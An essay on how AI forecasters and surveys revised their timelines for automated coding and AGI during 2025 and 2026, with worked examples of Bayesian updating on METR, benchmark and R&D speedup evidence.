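Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. With a constant hazard, it would have slipped by two years, to 2029. Keeping it at 2027 raised the implied hazard from about 14% a year to 24%. He wrote that things had gone mostly as he expected in the period from early 2022, which offers an explanation for the increase. A forecaster who expects AI to approach a threshold steadily should also expect the hazard to rise as it gets closer.

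The comparison is imperfect because Kokotajlo did not always forecast the same milestone. In November 2023, for example, he estimated when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

In 2025 both men moved their dates later, and surprising events accounted for little of the change. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because Lifland and another forecaster persuaded him with an argument about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. This is an example of a forecast moving because the forecaster discovered that more steps remained. In August, he moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

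In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt explains why he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He had thought it fairly plausible that progress in 2025 would be unusually fast, and it wasn't. He also saw a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033, because the existing trend had held up and was already quite fast, but he didn't think this outweighed the lack of unusually fast progress. A year in which progress merely stays on trend can therefore lower the probability of an early date while giving some reason to raise the probability of a later one.

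Lifland attributes his move from 2031 to 2033 to corrections to the group's model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He then pushed his forecast back another two years because of early results from a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents that model, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The delay therefore came mainly from a change of model, and the assumption about research speedup became important again a year later.

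### New data and new settings

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward its forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

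Their main evidence was the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

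A rough calculation shows how much each change mattered. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Getting from there to three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 11 doublings. That is 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one. Cutting the requirement to one year removes another six months. So the faster doubling accounts for nearly three quarters of the change. (The group's model is more complicated than this, and Kokotajlo's date moved by about 18 months instead of 22.)

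New evidence explains only part of each change. The faster doubling time came partly from newly tested models, and partly from METR's new version of its test and the group's further analysis of old results. The shorter requirement came from Kokotajlo's judgment about what a strong model implied. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Greenblatt corrects an account he had just given of his own views. He had moved to slightly longer timelines mostly by thinking harder, and he admits that his views aren't very stable on reflection.

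In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was now November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

In April, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028, and his August distribution implies roughly 60%. If he expected information to arrive evenly until that deadline, a typical revision over these four and a half months would have been about 20 points. The ten-point revision is therefore modest, as the group said, though many readers would have called it large.

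The shift may have come entirely from changes to the method and the question, rather than from news. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group added two forecasting methods, changed how its model handles the training of new systems, and settled an ambiguity in the question. From then on, members forecast on the assumption that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some had already been assuming this, and others hadn't thought much about it. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without having changed their mind about the technology.

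The members also admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had already seen the output of a simpler model. Proponents of the warning-sign view suspect this kind of anchoring, which readers could not detect from the dates alone.

One of those inputs is the best candidate for underreaction. The simpler model starts with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months, so reaching 20 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

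Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a much faster trend, with reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group thought an unusually strong model had exaggerated this trend, so it corrected the doubling time to 3.5 months. If we start from an uplift of 4 in August and use the corrected doubling time, the same formula gives an automated coder by about May 2027, a year earlier.

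Kokotajlo gave sensible reasons for discounting the surveys: employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, METR had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 (which it considered too low), and researchers he respected thought the doubling was slower. But he said he gave some weight to the opinions of others who had also not expected a sharp acceleration, so they may have reinforced one another's caution.

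### A result with less than a 4% chance

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report by four of its researchers, who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though the figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7.

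Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive in the group, a factor that high by November had less than a 4% chance. Within a week of the report, everyone who wrote the update thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

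Such a large revision can be coherent, because observing a result that had a 4% chance can multiply a probability by up to 25. The group had expected less acceleration, so the months when its dates barely moved are consistent with the same beliefs.

The group also kept its August model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match a factor of 1.7 in November. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Forecasters rarely do this kind of conditionalization, which separates the effect of the evidence from any change to the model. Anyone with the model could have run the same calculation in August and published the result as a conditional forecast.

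When the group also required a factor of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth, the dates moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

METR's estimate is uncertain, but filtering for exactly 1.7 treats it as certain. Suppose a forecaster gives the researcher a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. She thinks there is a 4% chance that the factor is at least 1.7, and would raise her forecast to 80% if she knew that it was. If she learned that the factor was lower, she should lower her forecast to about 28%. If she is 60% sure after reading the report that the factor is at least 1.7, her new forecast should be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 28, or about 59%. Someone who trusted the report less could reasonably change their forecast only a little.

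There are reasons to doubt the evidence for rapid AI progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which the company considers proprietary. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

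The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should have updated their forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he writes that many of the November updates feel like people "fixing their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. He changed his own views only slightly after the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before the report, already included an estimated speedup of at least 1.5x.

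That document came out after the August forecasts, so it can't show that they were too slow, but it suggests that the group had good evidence in late September and waited until November to publish a response. If the August forecasters made a mistake, well-informed people made it too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either.

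Part of that mistake came from the 2025 model, which had pushed dates later largely by assuming that AI would help less with AI research. For a while the evidence supported this assumption. The blog Second Thoughts noted that the group's own estimate of this help was only 17% of what its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted for that point. METR's November estimate puts this help five months *ahead* of the scenario. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again partly because one quantity was hard to measure, which is different from forgetting or ignoring the evidence.

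A reader of AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should make the group more certain of the date. The group correctly replied that uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise, especially if progress turned out slower.

Also in November, according to Inc. Russia, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a run of scientific results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. This revision is much easier to interpret because his deadline didn't change. He treated the results as about 1.9 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2028 as if it won't.

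### Surveys that ask new people

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

The forecast date was about the same in the 2016 and 2022 surveys because the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38. With a constant hazard, the wait would have stayed at 45 years and the date would have moved to 2067. Researchers in 2022 therefore expected somewhat faster progress than those in 2016. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 13 years earlier.

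The surveys mostly reached different people each time, so they can't show that researchers ignored six years of progress and then panicked. The wording of the question matters even more. In 2023, AI Impacts asked another group of respondents when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and their median was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, although such machines could presumably do every job. The change of wording moved the answer five times as far as a year of striking news did, so the news is hard to judge from the answers.

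The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel a more precise question. In April and May 2026, panelists gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Together, these answers imply that a typical expert gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

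These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so an expert could become more doubtful that AGI will ever arrive while her published date stays the same. An evaluator also can't tell from a single round whether the panel underreacted, but can now examine how its members' shorter-range forecasts turned out.

### Who underestimated progress

In October 2026, Todd, a member of that panel, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened. He found that almost everyone had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. AI company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who took what these leaders predicted for the next six months and expected it to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

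| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
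| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to formally validate the result. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

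Not every forecast was too low. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

These misses are good evidence that forecasters expected too little progress, but weaker evidence about who forecasts well. Most of these quantities depend on the same underlying pace, so the misses reflect only a few independent mistakes. When progress is faster than the consensus forecast, whoever always predicts faster progress will look best. The company leaders would have topped the ranking whether they had insight or just an incentive to sound confident.

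### Whether a near miss should move a distant date

Todd gives two explanations for his misses, with different consequences for a long-range forecast. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or return to the older trend, so his forecasts often fell halfway between. He also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. With steady progress, a score that rises from 2% to 4% will later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time. He had expected it to rise from 10% to about 12%.

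Correcting the first mistake should change people's dates for AGI because it concerns the pace of progress, but correcting the second, which concerns benchmarks, need not. Suppose a forecaster thinks the fast and slow trends are equally likely, and gives AGI by 2040 a 70% chance on the fast trend and 10% on the slow one, for an overall forecast of 40%. If a year of results is four times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one, she should raise her probability for the fast trend to 80% and her overall forecast to 58%.

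Now suppose another forecaster thinks AGI depends mainly on a discovery that nobody has made, so her forecast would be 45% under one trend and 35% under the other. She also starts at 40% and sees the same results, but her forecast should rise only to 43%. Two people can therefore be equally wrong about the benchmarks, and one of them can still be right to barely change her long-range forecast.

How early or late a milestone arrives also gives a rough check on a distant median. An expert might have said in August 2025 that AI would master FrontierMath in 2030 and reach AGI in 2050. AI mastered it about four years early. If she still thinks the remaining work will take 20 years, her AGI date should move to about 2046. It should be earlier still if the remaining work is similar, because she also underestimated the pace. She can stay at 2050 only if she thinks that mastering FrontierMath was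 never a step toward AGI, or that the remaining work will take longer than she had believed.

Both are possible. A benchmark gives AI well-defined problems and many jobs don't, so Naam's figures from inside OpenAI matter a great deal to this argument. But an expert who makes that reply should be able to name what AI still can't do and when she expects that to change. Todd once thought there might be a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and doing new mathematics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so anyone who forecast a late date because of that gap now needs another reason.

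The link between the panel's short-range and long-range views also does not appear to be simple. The superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than the experts did, but their conditional median for AGI is three years earlier. If slow short-range forecasts alone produced late dates, the superforecasters' median would be later than the experts'.
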